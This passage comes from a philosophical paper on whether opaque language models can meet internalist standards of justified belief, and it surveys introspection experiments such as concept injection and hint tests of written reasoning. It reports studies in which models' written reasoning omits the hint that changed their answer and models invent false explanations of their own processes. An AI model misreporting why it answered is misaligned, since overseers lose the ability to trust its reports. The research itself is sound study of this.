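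Smithies proposes a requirement that seems more demanding, on which a belief is justified if and only if it would survive ideal critical reflection on its actual basis. Likewise, a thinker has justification to believe *p* if and only if she would believe *p* after such reflection, on a basis she actually has. She does not need to be able to reflect, since an idealised counterpart can do it for her, so infants and animals can have justified beliefs. The counterpart knows no more about the world than the thinker does, and considers only what that information gives her justification to believe. Smithies defines ideal reflection as reflection that is fully justified. He admits that this is circular, but thinks the analysis is informative because it connects justification with a familiar activity.

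By this standard, the model has justification to believe that the bridge is closed, because a counterpart with the same information would see that the notice supports it. Whether the model's *belief* is justified depends on its basis, because Smithies doesn't count a belief as surviving if its basis has to change. A belief based on the notice's content survives. If the belief is based instead on the notice's official-sounding prose, the counterpart would still believe that the bridge was closed, but for a new reason. The model's belief would then be unjustified, even if the model knew all about its tendency to trust such prose.

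It is unclear whether the counterpart can tell what the belief is based on. If it has only the information an opaque model has, it may think the belief is based on the notice's content and wrongly keep the belief. If it knows the real basis, it has information the model lacks. Smithies could say that the basis is the same whether or not anyone identifies it, but then part of what makes the belief justified may be outside the model's perspective. This may be a further reason to follow him in stating access internalism as a claim about what one has justification to believe.

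The ideal is also very hard to meet. Gottlob Frege believed a logical principle, his Axiom V, from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction. Frege's belief would not have survived ideal reflection, though most people would call it justified. Smithies explains that we ordinarily judge people by how closely they approximate the ideal, given whatever human limitations are relevant in the context. Nobody has settled which limitations to allow for in a learned system. If opacity is one of them, an opaque system may do well by the relaxed standard even if it falls far short of the ideal.

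Smithies also separates justified belief from responsible belief. A thinker who cannot reflect on her beliefs and revise them is not responsible for them, even if they are justified. On this view, a model without that ability would be no more responsible for its beliefs than an infant is.

### Reasons a believer can name

Keeling's requirement concerns the reasons for which a thinker actually believes something. She claims that if someone believes *q* for the reason that *p*, and has the necessary concepts and rational capacities, they are in a position to form a justified true belief that *p* is their reason. Such reasons are only "nearly" self-intimating because a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge.

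Keeling argues that a reason makes a belief intelligible to the person who holds it. Clara reads in the newspaper that the president is in town. She thinks the report is good evidence, but she does not come to believe it. That afternoon she acquires a reliable sixth sense, which makes her believe it. When a friend asks why she believes it, no reason comes to mind. Oscar has obsessive-compulsive disorder, which makes him believe that every table is dirty. Today his medication has begun to work, and seeing crumbs on a table helps sustain his belief that it is dirty. He agrees that crumbs are good evidence, but he assumes that his disorder is responsible for the belief, as usual. Keeling judges that neither Clara nor Oscar believes for a reason.

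Oscar is the more doubtful example. The crumbs are good evidence, he recognises this, and they help sustain his belief. One could reasonably say that he does believe because of the crumbs and is wrong about why he believes. An opaque model that believes something because of the notice, but explains its belief some other way, would be in much the same position. So anyone who disagrees with Keeling about Oscar has little reason to fault the model for failing her requirement.

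If Keeling is right, an opaque model can still meet the requirement in some cases. It must be able to tell that it believes the bridge is closed because the notice says so, but it does not have to know what general tendency makes it believe such notices. If official prose produced the belief and the model cannot find this out, the prose is a cause of the belief but not the model's reason for it. Keeling counts a reason that someone has momentarily forgotten, but not a repressed motive, because repression is a systematic obstacle to knowing the motive, as opacity would be for a model.

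The requirement applies only to thinkers with concepts such as *belief* and *reason*. Keeling allows that a cat may believe something for a reason without being able to say so, even to itself. Language models use these words competently, and if this means they have the concepts, the requirement applies to them. A model could then lose its reasons by becoming more capable. Early in training, it might hold a belief for a reason, as a cat can. Once it had the concepts but still lacked self-knowledge, the same causal link would no longer be enough. Keeling accepts this consequence for humans, on the principle that we expect more of those who can do more.

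Her account of how people discover their reasons is also a problem for opaque systems. She suggests that people who want to know why they believe something ask what good reasons there are to believe it, and take the answer to be their own reason. This works if their beliefs mostly rest on what they regard as good reasons. A model that has learned from human explanations may be very good at listing reasons, but it could produce the same list whether the notice's content or its prose caused the belief. Experiments are needed to find out whether models' reports are any better than this.

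### Norms a system can use without knowing them

Pollock's version of internalism seems to suit systems that lack self-knowledge. In his view, epistemic norms guide people the way norms for riding a bicycle do. A rider learns to turn the handlebars to the right when the bicycle leans right, and afterwards does so without thinking. Her brain has no access to the lean itself, but it can access her sensations of balance and her thought that the bicycle is leaning. A usable norm must therefore refer to states that are "directly accessible" to the mechanisms that direct her behaviour, meaning that these mechanisms can respond to the states without her first forming a belief about them. Pollock defines internal states as those directly accessible to the mechanisms that direct reasoning, and leaves it to psychologists to find out which states these are.

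On this definition, an opaque system can have access to everything its norms refer to. It needs to respond to its own states but does not have to know that it does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*, Pollock built his theory into a computer program, OSCAR, because he thought that a theory of rationality could be correct only if someone could implement it. In *OSCAR*, Pollock describes an agent that has to act while ignorant of most matters of fact. It uses defeasible reasoning, so it can draw a conclusion and withdraw it if new information undermines its support. Like a language model, such a program applies a rule by running it and needs no belief about the rule. But Pollock wrote OSCAR's rules to fit a theory of correct reasoning, whereas a language model acquires whatever dispositions do well in training.

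This difference matters because Pollock says that a belief is justified if and only if the thinker holds it in conformance with the norms that actually govern her reasoning. If trust in official prose governs the model's reasoning, that alone would seem to justify its belief about the bridge. Pollock can reply that not every tendency is a norm. When a friend of his once drove into a snowstorm, he caught himself thinking that she must have taken a coat. He had no reason to think so, and he realised that this was wishful thinking. Wishful thinking comes as naturally as seeing, but he "knew better" even while he was doing it. A learned system would need a similar difference between its norms and its lapses. If the model consistently gave up beliefs once it noticed that it held them only because of the prose they were stated in, that would be evidence of such a difference.

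Pollock's other reply is less convincing. He holds that a thinker's norms determine which concepts she has, so people with different norms have different concepts and their norms cannot really conflict. If so, a model that treated official prose as a basic reason to believe a claim would not be misjudging anything by our standards, because it would be thinking with different concepts. Yet if such a model told someone that an open bridge was closed, most people would say it was wrong about the bridge.

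In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, Pollock adds that a rational agent needs introspectible reasoning, which an opaque system may lack. Much human belief comes from what he calls "quick and inflexible" modules, such as the one that predicts where a baseball will land. People can introspect the beliefs these modules produce but not how the modules produce them, so Pollock excludes modules from rational assessment, which he limits to introspectible processes. In a rational agent, slower, introspectible reasoning must monitor the modules and override them when necessary. If a language model consists entirely of such modules, as Pollock thinks many animals may, its belief-forming processes are neither rational nor irrational. A model can write out its reasoning step by step, but this would help it meet Pollock's condition only if the written steps controlled its answers.

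Pollock also argues that no reliabilist norm could direct an agent's thinking, because no system can respond to how reliable its processes actually are. Training complicates this claim because it changes a model's weights according to how well its outputs actually do. Real success can therefore shape the model's dispositions, even though the model cannot consult its success rate when it forms a belief. Pollock could fairly answer that something that shaped a disposition in the past is not a norm the agent follows now. But that answer is no objection to reliabilists who wanted only to say which beliefs are justified, not to tell thinkers what to do.

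McAllister (2023), in *Rescuing a Traditional Argument for Internalism*, uses the idea of direct accessibility to defend Descartes and Locke's view that people could guarantee that their beliefs were justified by forming them carefully enough, even in a world arranged to deceive them. He argues that this is possible without any special knowledge of one's own mind. The thinker needs dispositions that respond only to the right mental states, and those states must be her reasons for her beliefs as well as their causes. On the resulting view, which he calls "causal internalism", justification depends only on mental states that are directly accessible to the systems that form beliefs.

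McAllister gives a strict test for which states are directly accessible. Suppose a man believes his laundry is done because he heard the dryer go off on a Wednesday. His hearing it *on a Wednesday* is not directly accessible in McAllister's sense, because the day made no difference to his belief. Strictly, the fact that he heard it, rather than only seemed to hear it, is not directly accessible either. For the model, the test is whether changing the notice's content while keeping the prose the same would change the belief. If only the prose matters, the model does not comply with a norm about the content of notices, even if it can explain that norm well.

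An opaque system could meet the requirements discussed so far. But McAllister also argues that only conscious states, or states such as beliefs that tend to produce conscious experiences, can be reasons as well as causes. On his view, a belief caused by unconscious computation would be more like a reflex. If he is right and language models are not conscious, none of their beliefs is rationally formed, and perfect self-knowledge would not change that. One can accept the rest of causal internalism without this claim about consciousness, and McAllister is unsure whether internalism needs any awareness requirement.

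Bergmann doubts that a view without such a requirement should be called internalist, since it allows most of a person's justified beliefs to be justified by states she could never be aware of. The title of the Gifford Lectures' *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism* expresses a similar reservation. The label matters less than the choice of what counts as access. Pollock and McAllister treat access as a kind of causal sensitivity, which makes internalism easier for opaque systems to satisfy, whereas traditional access internalists wanted the thinker to be able to *tell* what supported her belief.

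| Requirement | Access it demands | Can an opaque system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentalism | None | Yes |
| Survival under ideal reflection (Smithies) | Justification to believe that the ground supports the belief | Yes, if the belief rests on a good ground |
| Nearly self-intimating reasons (Keeling) | Ability to identify the reason for which it believes | Only when it can identify that reason; the requirement lapses if it lacks the concepts |
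| Norms usable by the reasoning system (Pollock) | Causal sensitivity to the states its norms mention | Yes, if its norms differ from its lapses; doubtful if reasoning must be introspectible |
| Causal internalism (McAllister) | Causal sensitivity to the states that justify | Yes, unless reasons must be conscious and it has no conscious states |

None of these requires a system to know its own dispositions. The planning requirement comes closest, because a planner has to predict what will happen if it adopts a plan.

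### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, a clairvoyant, is the most influential case against beliefs that are accurate but opaque. Norman is completely reliable about certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, or for or against his having it. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York City. He has no other evidence about where the president is. BonJour thinks it is irrational of Norman to hold this belief, and many philosophers agree.

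A language model could be in a position like Norman's. Asked whether a certain compound dissolves in water, it answers from what it learned in training, and it is right about such questions 98 per cent of the time. But it cannot cite anything in support of its answer, and nobody has told it how reliable it is. By Smithies's standard, Norman has no justification to believe that the president is in New York, because he has no justification to believe that he has such justification. The same would be true of the model's belief about the compound. By Keeling's standard, neither Norman nor the model believes for a reason.

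Norman, however, has no ground for his belief. The model that read the council's notice does have one, so the verdict on Norman does not apply to it, even if it has as little information about its own dispositions as he has about his. The case counts much more against opaque systems when they answer from memory than when they answer from something they have read.

The remedy for Norman is also fairly modest. Pollock says that someone who discovered that her visions reliably showed what was about to happen could reasonably start to rely on them, by ordinary induction. She would not need to know how clairvoyance worked. Similarly, a model that had learned how often it answered questions about solubility correctly would have a reason to trust its answers, even if it knew nothing about the disposition behind them. As with a plan judged by its record, though, the success rate may mislead when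 circumstances change.

The boldest externalist reply to BonJour is that Norman's belief is justified. Small children trust their eyes without any evidence that vision is reliable, and if lacking such evidence makes Norman's belief unjustified, it should make theirs unjustified too. An internalist will answer that children have visual experiences as grounds, whereas Norman has none. The externalist can then ask whether Norman's belief would be justified if it came with a vivid feeling that the president was in New York. If so, the difference between justified and unjustified belief seems rather slight. If not, the internalist has to explain why visual experience is different.

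A reliabilist can also agree with BonJour, because Goldman's definition takes account of other reliable processes that the thinker could have used. If Norman had considered where his belief came from, ordinary reasoning might have led him to drop it.

Alston suggested that the two sides may not really disagree. Norman's belief has one good feature, since a reliable process produced it, and lacks another. Hila (2024) draws a similar distinction in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, arguing that language models come close to meeting the reliabilist standard but do not meet the internalist one, because they pass on information whose basis other people have already worked out. Hila worries that people who rely on this information without understanding it will have less justified beliefs. This account of language models fits the model that answers from memory better than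 the one that reads the notice, because Hila ties reflective knowledge to having access to well-grounded reasons, and a model with the notice in front of it may have that access.

### Whether people do any better

People are often wrong about why they believe things, too. In an experiment that Keeling recounts, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked people which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People tended to choose the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by features such as its sheerness. Hilary Kornblith argues from findings like this that philosophers overrate reflection, because people who search for the reasons behind a belief often make up respectable ones, and so become more confident without becoming more accurate.

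These findings suggest an argument from parity. Humans often misreport the causes of their beliefs, but many of their beliefs are still rational. So rational belief does not require knowing what caused the belief, and lacking this knowledge cannot disqualify a learned system.

The argument is sound for dispositions. If rational belief required knowing one's own belief-forming tendencies, hardly anyone would have a rational belief, and the regress is a separate reason to reject that requirement. But the participants in the stockings experiment probably believed irrationally, because the position of a pair of stockings is no evidence of its quality, so the experiment does not give an example of a belief that is rational despite its hidden cause. A model that believed a notice because of its prose would probably be irrational too, even though people make the same mistake.

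Keeling also thinks such errors are less common than they appear. Someone may believe a vase is valuable because it looks valuable, and if she gives that as her reason she is right, even if she cannot say which features make it look that way. Another person may believe the cat dislikes her because it left her lap. She may draw this conclusion only because she is generally suspicious, but the cat's departure is still her reason. Keeling accepts that people can claim reasons they don't have, as the participants did, but holds that their actual reasons cannot be permanently hidden from them.

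Cabitza and Colombo (2026) give the parity argument a different form in *Beyond Epistemia*, a response to Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Quattrociocchi and colleagues coined "Epistemia" for a situation in which plausible wording replaces judgment, so that people feel they know something that nobody has properly assessed. They compare human judgment with text generation in seven stages and find that models lack, among other things, perceptual grounding, stable beliefs and the ability to monitor their own thinking. Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but think the comparison is unfair, because it includes the human's body, history and error-catching institutions but leaves out the model's users, search tools and surrounding organisations. They trace this to an "internalist residue", the assumption that a claim's authority must come from capacities inside whoever makes it. They also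 cite Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued in 1868 that people know their own minds by inference from external facts.

Cabitza and Colombo are right that people correct many of their errors with the help of written records, replication and hostile reviewers, but their conclusion is about practices of inquiry. A telescope helps astronomers know things without perceiving anything, and a language model could likewise contribute to human knowledge without having beliefs. They also deny that present models are epistemic subjects comparable to humans. An internalist about rational belief can agree with all of this. The argument shows that a model can be useful to inquiry without meeting internalist standards, and leaves open whether it meets them.

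Parity could also mean that humans fail the standard. Which conclusion to draw depends on what the standard is for. Smithies treats justification as an ideal, and he quotes David Christensen's remark that in epistemology "we need not grade on effort". Human failure to meet an ideal is no reason to lower it, and humans and models can both fail in the same cases. Pollock wants norms that can direct a thinker's reasoning, and a norm that no thinker could follow can't do that, so for him general human failure would show that philosophers had misdescribed the norm. Keeling defends her requirement by describing what ordinary reasons do for people who have them, so it would be hard to defend if people usually couldn't identify their reasons.

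Parity also assumes that people and models are roughly alike in how well they know their own reasons. A person who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings may be right about why she took an umbrella this morning. If models can identify their reasons in everyday cases about as often as people can, an internalist who accepts most human beliefs as rational has no good ground for rejecting models' beliefs because of opacity. If models' explanations have little connection with what produces their answers even in simple cases, the comparison with people gives much less support for counting their beliefs as rational.

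## What language models can report about their states and reasons

Whether language models know their own reasons about as well as people do is partly an empirical question. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, which it can imitate. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its answer listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and described reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. To find out whether models ever describe their own processes more accurately, researchers need a definition of introspection and an independent way to know what is happening inside the model.

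### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The story about the poem fails this test because Gemini was most likely imitating how people write about writing.

Another of their examples passes. A model's sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The model has no direct access to the setting and cannot have learned its current value in training. With the temperature set low, Gemini Pro 1.0 estimated that it was "relatively low" because its recent answers had been consistent and unsurprising. The temperature had affected the text and the text led to the report, so there was a causal link. (At a high temperature, the same prompt did not produce an accurate report.)

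Anyone else who read that text could have drawn the same conclusion, so *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) requires privileged access. It counts a model as introspecting only if the model's answers match its own internal knowledge better than they match the knowledge of another, nearly identical model.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

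- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so it would change if the state did.
- This influence is internal and does not pass through the model's own output, which rules out the temperature case.
- The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not merely translate the state into words.

The last condition is the hardest to test. Suppose someone alters a model's internal state so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and finish with "love" only because that word had become likely. The answer would be true and would depend on the altered state, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself before it finished the sentence.

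Different internalist views require different definitions of introspection. Keeling asks only that a thinker be in a position to form a justified true belief about her reason. The thinker might infer this belief from her own earlier answers, so a causal link may be enough. Access internalists require her to find her grounds by reflection, which excludes reading her own output as a stranger would, so they also need Lindsey's third condition. Those who say she must recognise a ground *as* supporting her belief need something like the fourth. Pollock and McAllister need less than any of these definitions, and mentalists need no introspection at all.

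Access internalism doesn't strictly require people to have better access to their own reasons than outsiders do, though privileged access suits the traditional idea that people know their own minds in a special way. If a brain scanner let a doctor identify a patient's reasons as accurately as the patient could, the patient would still have access to them.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, changed a model's internal state and asked the model about it. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and at each layer the token has a list of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded the activations when a prompt asked the model to talk about bread, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern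 to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

He did this with 50 randomly chosen words. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could have worked out the answer from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial Claude models never claimed to detect one.

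To test whether injections simply make a model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the answer was plainly no. The injections did not produce more yes answers. Injecting random patterns was also less effective than injecting concepts. Even when the random patterns were much stronger, Opus 4.1 claimed to notice only 9 in 100 of them.

Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. Stronger injections could make the model talk about the concept instead of noticing it. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

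These rates make a model's yes much more informative than its no. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and a model detects 20 per cent of the injections, never raises a false alarm, and otherwise says no. A yes then guarantees that there was an injection, but a no only lowers the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44. A model that concluded nothing odd had happened because it noticed nothing odd would have almost no evidence for that conclusion.

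Other researchers have repeated the experiment with open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts and two of the largest such models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Google's Gemma3-27B from different stages of training.

| Model | Claims a detection after an injection | Claims a detection without one | Source |
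|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, also naming the concept | 0 of 100 | Lindsey |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma3-27B, pre-training only | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% | Macar and colleagues |
| Gemma3-27B, fully trained | 10.8% | 0% | Macar and colleagues |
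| Gemma3-27B, fully trained, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | Macar and colleagues |

The rates for Qwen and Llama exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often caused. Thirty trials without a false alarm also don't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent.

Gemma's performance depends heavily on the training that follows pre-training. After pre-training alone, it reports detections as often when there is nothing to detect as when there is. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, Macar and colleagues traced the improvement to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. But later training can also hide the ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts much as they learn to refuse requests, so they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals. Its detection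 rate rose about sixfold, and false alarms rose to 7.3 per cent.

Models also detect an injection more easily than they identify the injected concept. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer, and 74.8 per cent of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If it had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the concept word before they asked the question, its identification improved more than its detection. They conclude that the model detects something unusual and then works out what it was by other means. Macar and colleagues found that largely separate mechanisms in different layers handle detection and identification.

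This is a significant limitation for an internalist. A person who realises that something has interfered with her thinking has higher-order evidence, as the pilot Aisha did. But if she does not know what interfered, she does not know what her belief rests on.

### Whether the reports are about the model's own state

In small models, apparent detection of an injected thought can be just a tendency to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared how far an injection pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards "yes" on questions about an injected thought and on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The two shifts were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength, with a correlation of 0.999. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) likewise explains detection rates above 90 per cent as a general shift towards "yes".

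Larger models pass this simple check, though not every version of it. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether it felt as though it had hands, and under injection it said yes 29 per cent of the time at one of the best settings. It also agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, Qwen reported an injected thought more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so some real detection remains after allowing for the bias. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

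Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect*, raise a deeper problem with Lindsey's design. "Someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of them the model is responding to. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but didn't inject anything into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no interference, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no interference".

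This counts against the claim that the models recognize interference with their activations as interference. It is weaker evidence that they lack introspection. Singh and colleagues themselves point out that a genuine inner monitor could represent a state without representing its cause. Someone who notices she is preoccupied with bread is aware of her own state even if she can't tell whether hypnosis or an advertisement caused it.

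Their other objection is that a model could tell the cases apart without representing its internal state as its own. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. It would be reliable, and its reports would depend on its internal state, but it would lack this second-order representation. Singh and colleagues want evidence that models have it, and think that evidence will have to come partly from looking at how models work inside.

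*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this kind. The researchers gave a model a text with ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which it was. A general tendency to say yes would not help it choose among ten places. The researchers also read the answer from the model's first output token, so it could not use its own earlier output as a clue. Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B picked the right place 54, 44 and 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The models rarely pointed to the concept when it was written into the text instead of injected, so they were not simply looking for an odd word.

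Llama performed less well when nothing was injected, correctly answering "none" in 63 per cent of trials on average and in only 13 per cent when the labels were digits in shuffled order. Zou and colleagues also used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

The researchers then traced the answers to attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. One group, the "gate heads", affects whether the model reports an injection at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the location. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the location.

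Zou and colleagues answer the charge of mere anomaly detection by arguing that such detection can itself be introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspective if the report depends on the change, does not go through the model's output, and does not directly translate the change into an answer. The dispute is therefore partly about how to define introspection. For Pollock's internalism, even Singh and colleagues' threshold program has enough access, because it responds to its own state. An access internalist who wants the thinker to recognise her states has reason to side with Singh and colleagues and require more than such a response.

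### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model may contain information about its own state and still be unable to report it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. He compared their answers with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing. On his main measure, 0.5 means that a model cannot tell altered runs from sham runs, and the pooled score was 0.5007.

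The activations did, however, contain the information, since a simple classifier trained on them could tell altered runs from sham runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75 per cent in another. A model trained specifically for the task correctly identified all 100 alterations and all 100 shams in a test with patterns it had not been trained on. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower when the alteration was real.

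Ferrara's models failed where those of Zou and colleagues succeeded. The two sets of models were of similar size, so size doesn't explain the difference, which probably has more to do with method. Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best for each model, and offered a fixed list of answers, whereas Ferrara made several kinds of change and asked about them in the middle of other work. If so, a model's success on a carefully tuned task is weak evidence of how often it can report its states in normal use.

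Song and colleagues found a similar gap in models' knowledge of language, without altering anything. They used pairs of sentences like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", which differ in one feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. They measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences:

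ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The other measure, ΔMeta, compares the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers when asked which sentence is better English, or whether each is acceptable. The study used 21 open-weight models and eight ways of asking the question.

Both methods usually favoured the grammatical sentence but often disagreed about particular pairs. Their agreement score was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of other models. Similar models predicted each other well, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Once the researchers accounted for similarity, a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

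Comparing nearly identical models is a strict control, but if two models assign almost the same probabilities, even perfect reports by one would fit the other almost as well, leaving little advantage to detect. Song and colleagues reduce this problem by using many models of varying similarity and leaving out the pairs on which nearly all the models agreed.

The question also may not have required introspection, because "Is this sentence acceptable?" is about English, and a model could answer it well without consulting its own probabilities. And the probability of a string of words is not obviously a ground for believing that the string is grammatical. The experiment does show that the knowledge a model uses to produce sentences need not be what it relies on when someone asks about them.

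In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens, a tool meant to identify which internal states a model can put into words. It measures the average effect of each internal activation, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes, and so picks out the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace*, 2026). The resulting set of representations is called the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places it within a band of the model's middle layers.

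Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the theory that a small part of the brain's activity is available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most processing is automatic and unavailable for these purposes. Inspired by this theory, Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something that works in a similar way.

If they are right, access internalists have a principled reason to hold that only states in the J-space could be grounds the model has access to, however strongly other states affect its beliefs. Mentalists could count states both inside and outside the J-space, provided that those states are mental. But as Lindsey's example of "love" shows, a model can be poised to say a word without recognising a state of its own. A state that the model can put into words also need not be the basis of a particular belief. For example, a council notice could bring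 both *closure* and *official* into the J-space, and the model might still be unable to identify which one its belief was based on.

### Reasons for an answer just given

Noticing a planted thought is different from knowing why one gave an answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text appears to record their reasons, and researchers can test whether it does by adding hints to questions. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the question comes with a note that an expert favours C. The note has changed the answer, so researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions the note.

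Work from 2023, described in *Latent Introspection* (2026), showed that models make up explanations for answers produced by biasing features of a prompt. In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models trained to reason in writing and found that their reasoning did not always mention the hint that had changed their answer. Ferrara says such explanations systematically misreport what causes a model's behaviour. He also notes the opposite mismatch in DeepSeek-R1, whose written reasoning on politically sensitive subjects contained information that its final answers left out.

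A model that does not mention a hint may still have had access to its reason. It might have identified the hint if asked, or its training may have discouraged it from admitting that it relied on one. Keeling's requirement concerns what a thinker is in a position to believe about her reasons, not what she volunteers. The tests are stronger evidence against the suggestion that written reasoning could meet Pollock's demand for introspectible reasoning. If a hint changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions it, something outside the written steps helped decide the answer.

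They also matter for whether the belief is well founded. An expert's opinion can be a good ground for choosing C. But if a model chose C because of the note and then argued from geography, it would be giving a reason that had not persuaded it without the note. On Smithies's view, its belief would survive reflection if the expert's opinion was good evidence. The model would still be wrong about what its belief was based on.

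In a different kind of example, from arithmetic, researchers found in 2025 that a model explained an addition by the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one, although it had computed the sum another way. Lindsey cites this work as showing that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use to calculate. The model was wrong only about how it got from the ground to the belief, and could still be right that its answer rested on the two numbers. But the example suggests that models draw such explanations from how people do the task, since this one described how people add, much as Gemini described how people write poems.

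One of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model can both access its earlier internal states and invent explanations for them. Lindsey asked a Claude model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into its answer, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a story about why bread had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting "bread" only after the answer did not have a similar effect.

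The model therefore seems to use some record of what it had been about to say, rather than only judging whether the word fits the sentence. This makes its report sensitive to an earlier state. Its explanation of that state was false, however, because the word was there only because Lindsey had inserted it. A person can similarly remember an intention correctly but invent the motive for it.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on what a belief is based on, and Singh and colleagues re-examine their work. The test uses conflicts between what a model learned in training and the information in its prompt. For instance, the model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris, while the prompt supplies evidence for Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured the strength of each belief inside the model and sorted the results into three groups. They then gave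 the model some examples and asked it to predict which group a new case belonged to. The model succeeded, which they took as evidence that it could introspect on its beliefs.

Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the strength of a model's learned belief using only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers did as well as the models or better. They were correct 50 per cent of the time for Llama-3-70B, which had managed 46 per cent itself, and 57 per cent of the time for Gemma-3-27B, which had managed 48 per cent. Models tend to hold on to some facts more firmly than others, perhaps because some names are more common in their training text, so one can guess which belief will be stronger from the names alone. The models could therefore have done just as well without access to the strength of their beliefs, though the result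 does not show that they lacked it.

### Whether models could do better than people

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, defend a much more optimistic view. They argue that language models may be capable of genuine introspection and may even be better at it than humans. Their positive case is that models process a great deal of information and are very good at finding patterns, so they may develop better theories of how minds work than people have. A better theory could make them more reliable about themselves. Cappelen and Dever consider five objections and reject them all:

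1. Training data contain no direct route to self-knowledge.
2. A model's knowledge is static, whereas mental states change from moment to moment.
3. Reinforcement learning distorts what models say about themselves.
4. Models themselves deny having inner experience.
5. Models only imitate language and do not understand it.

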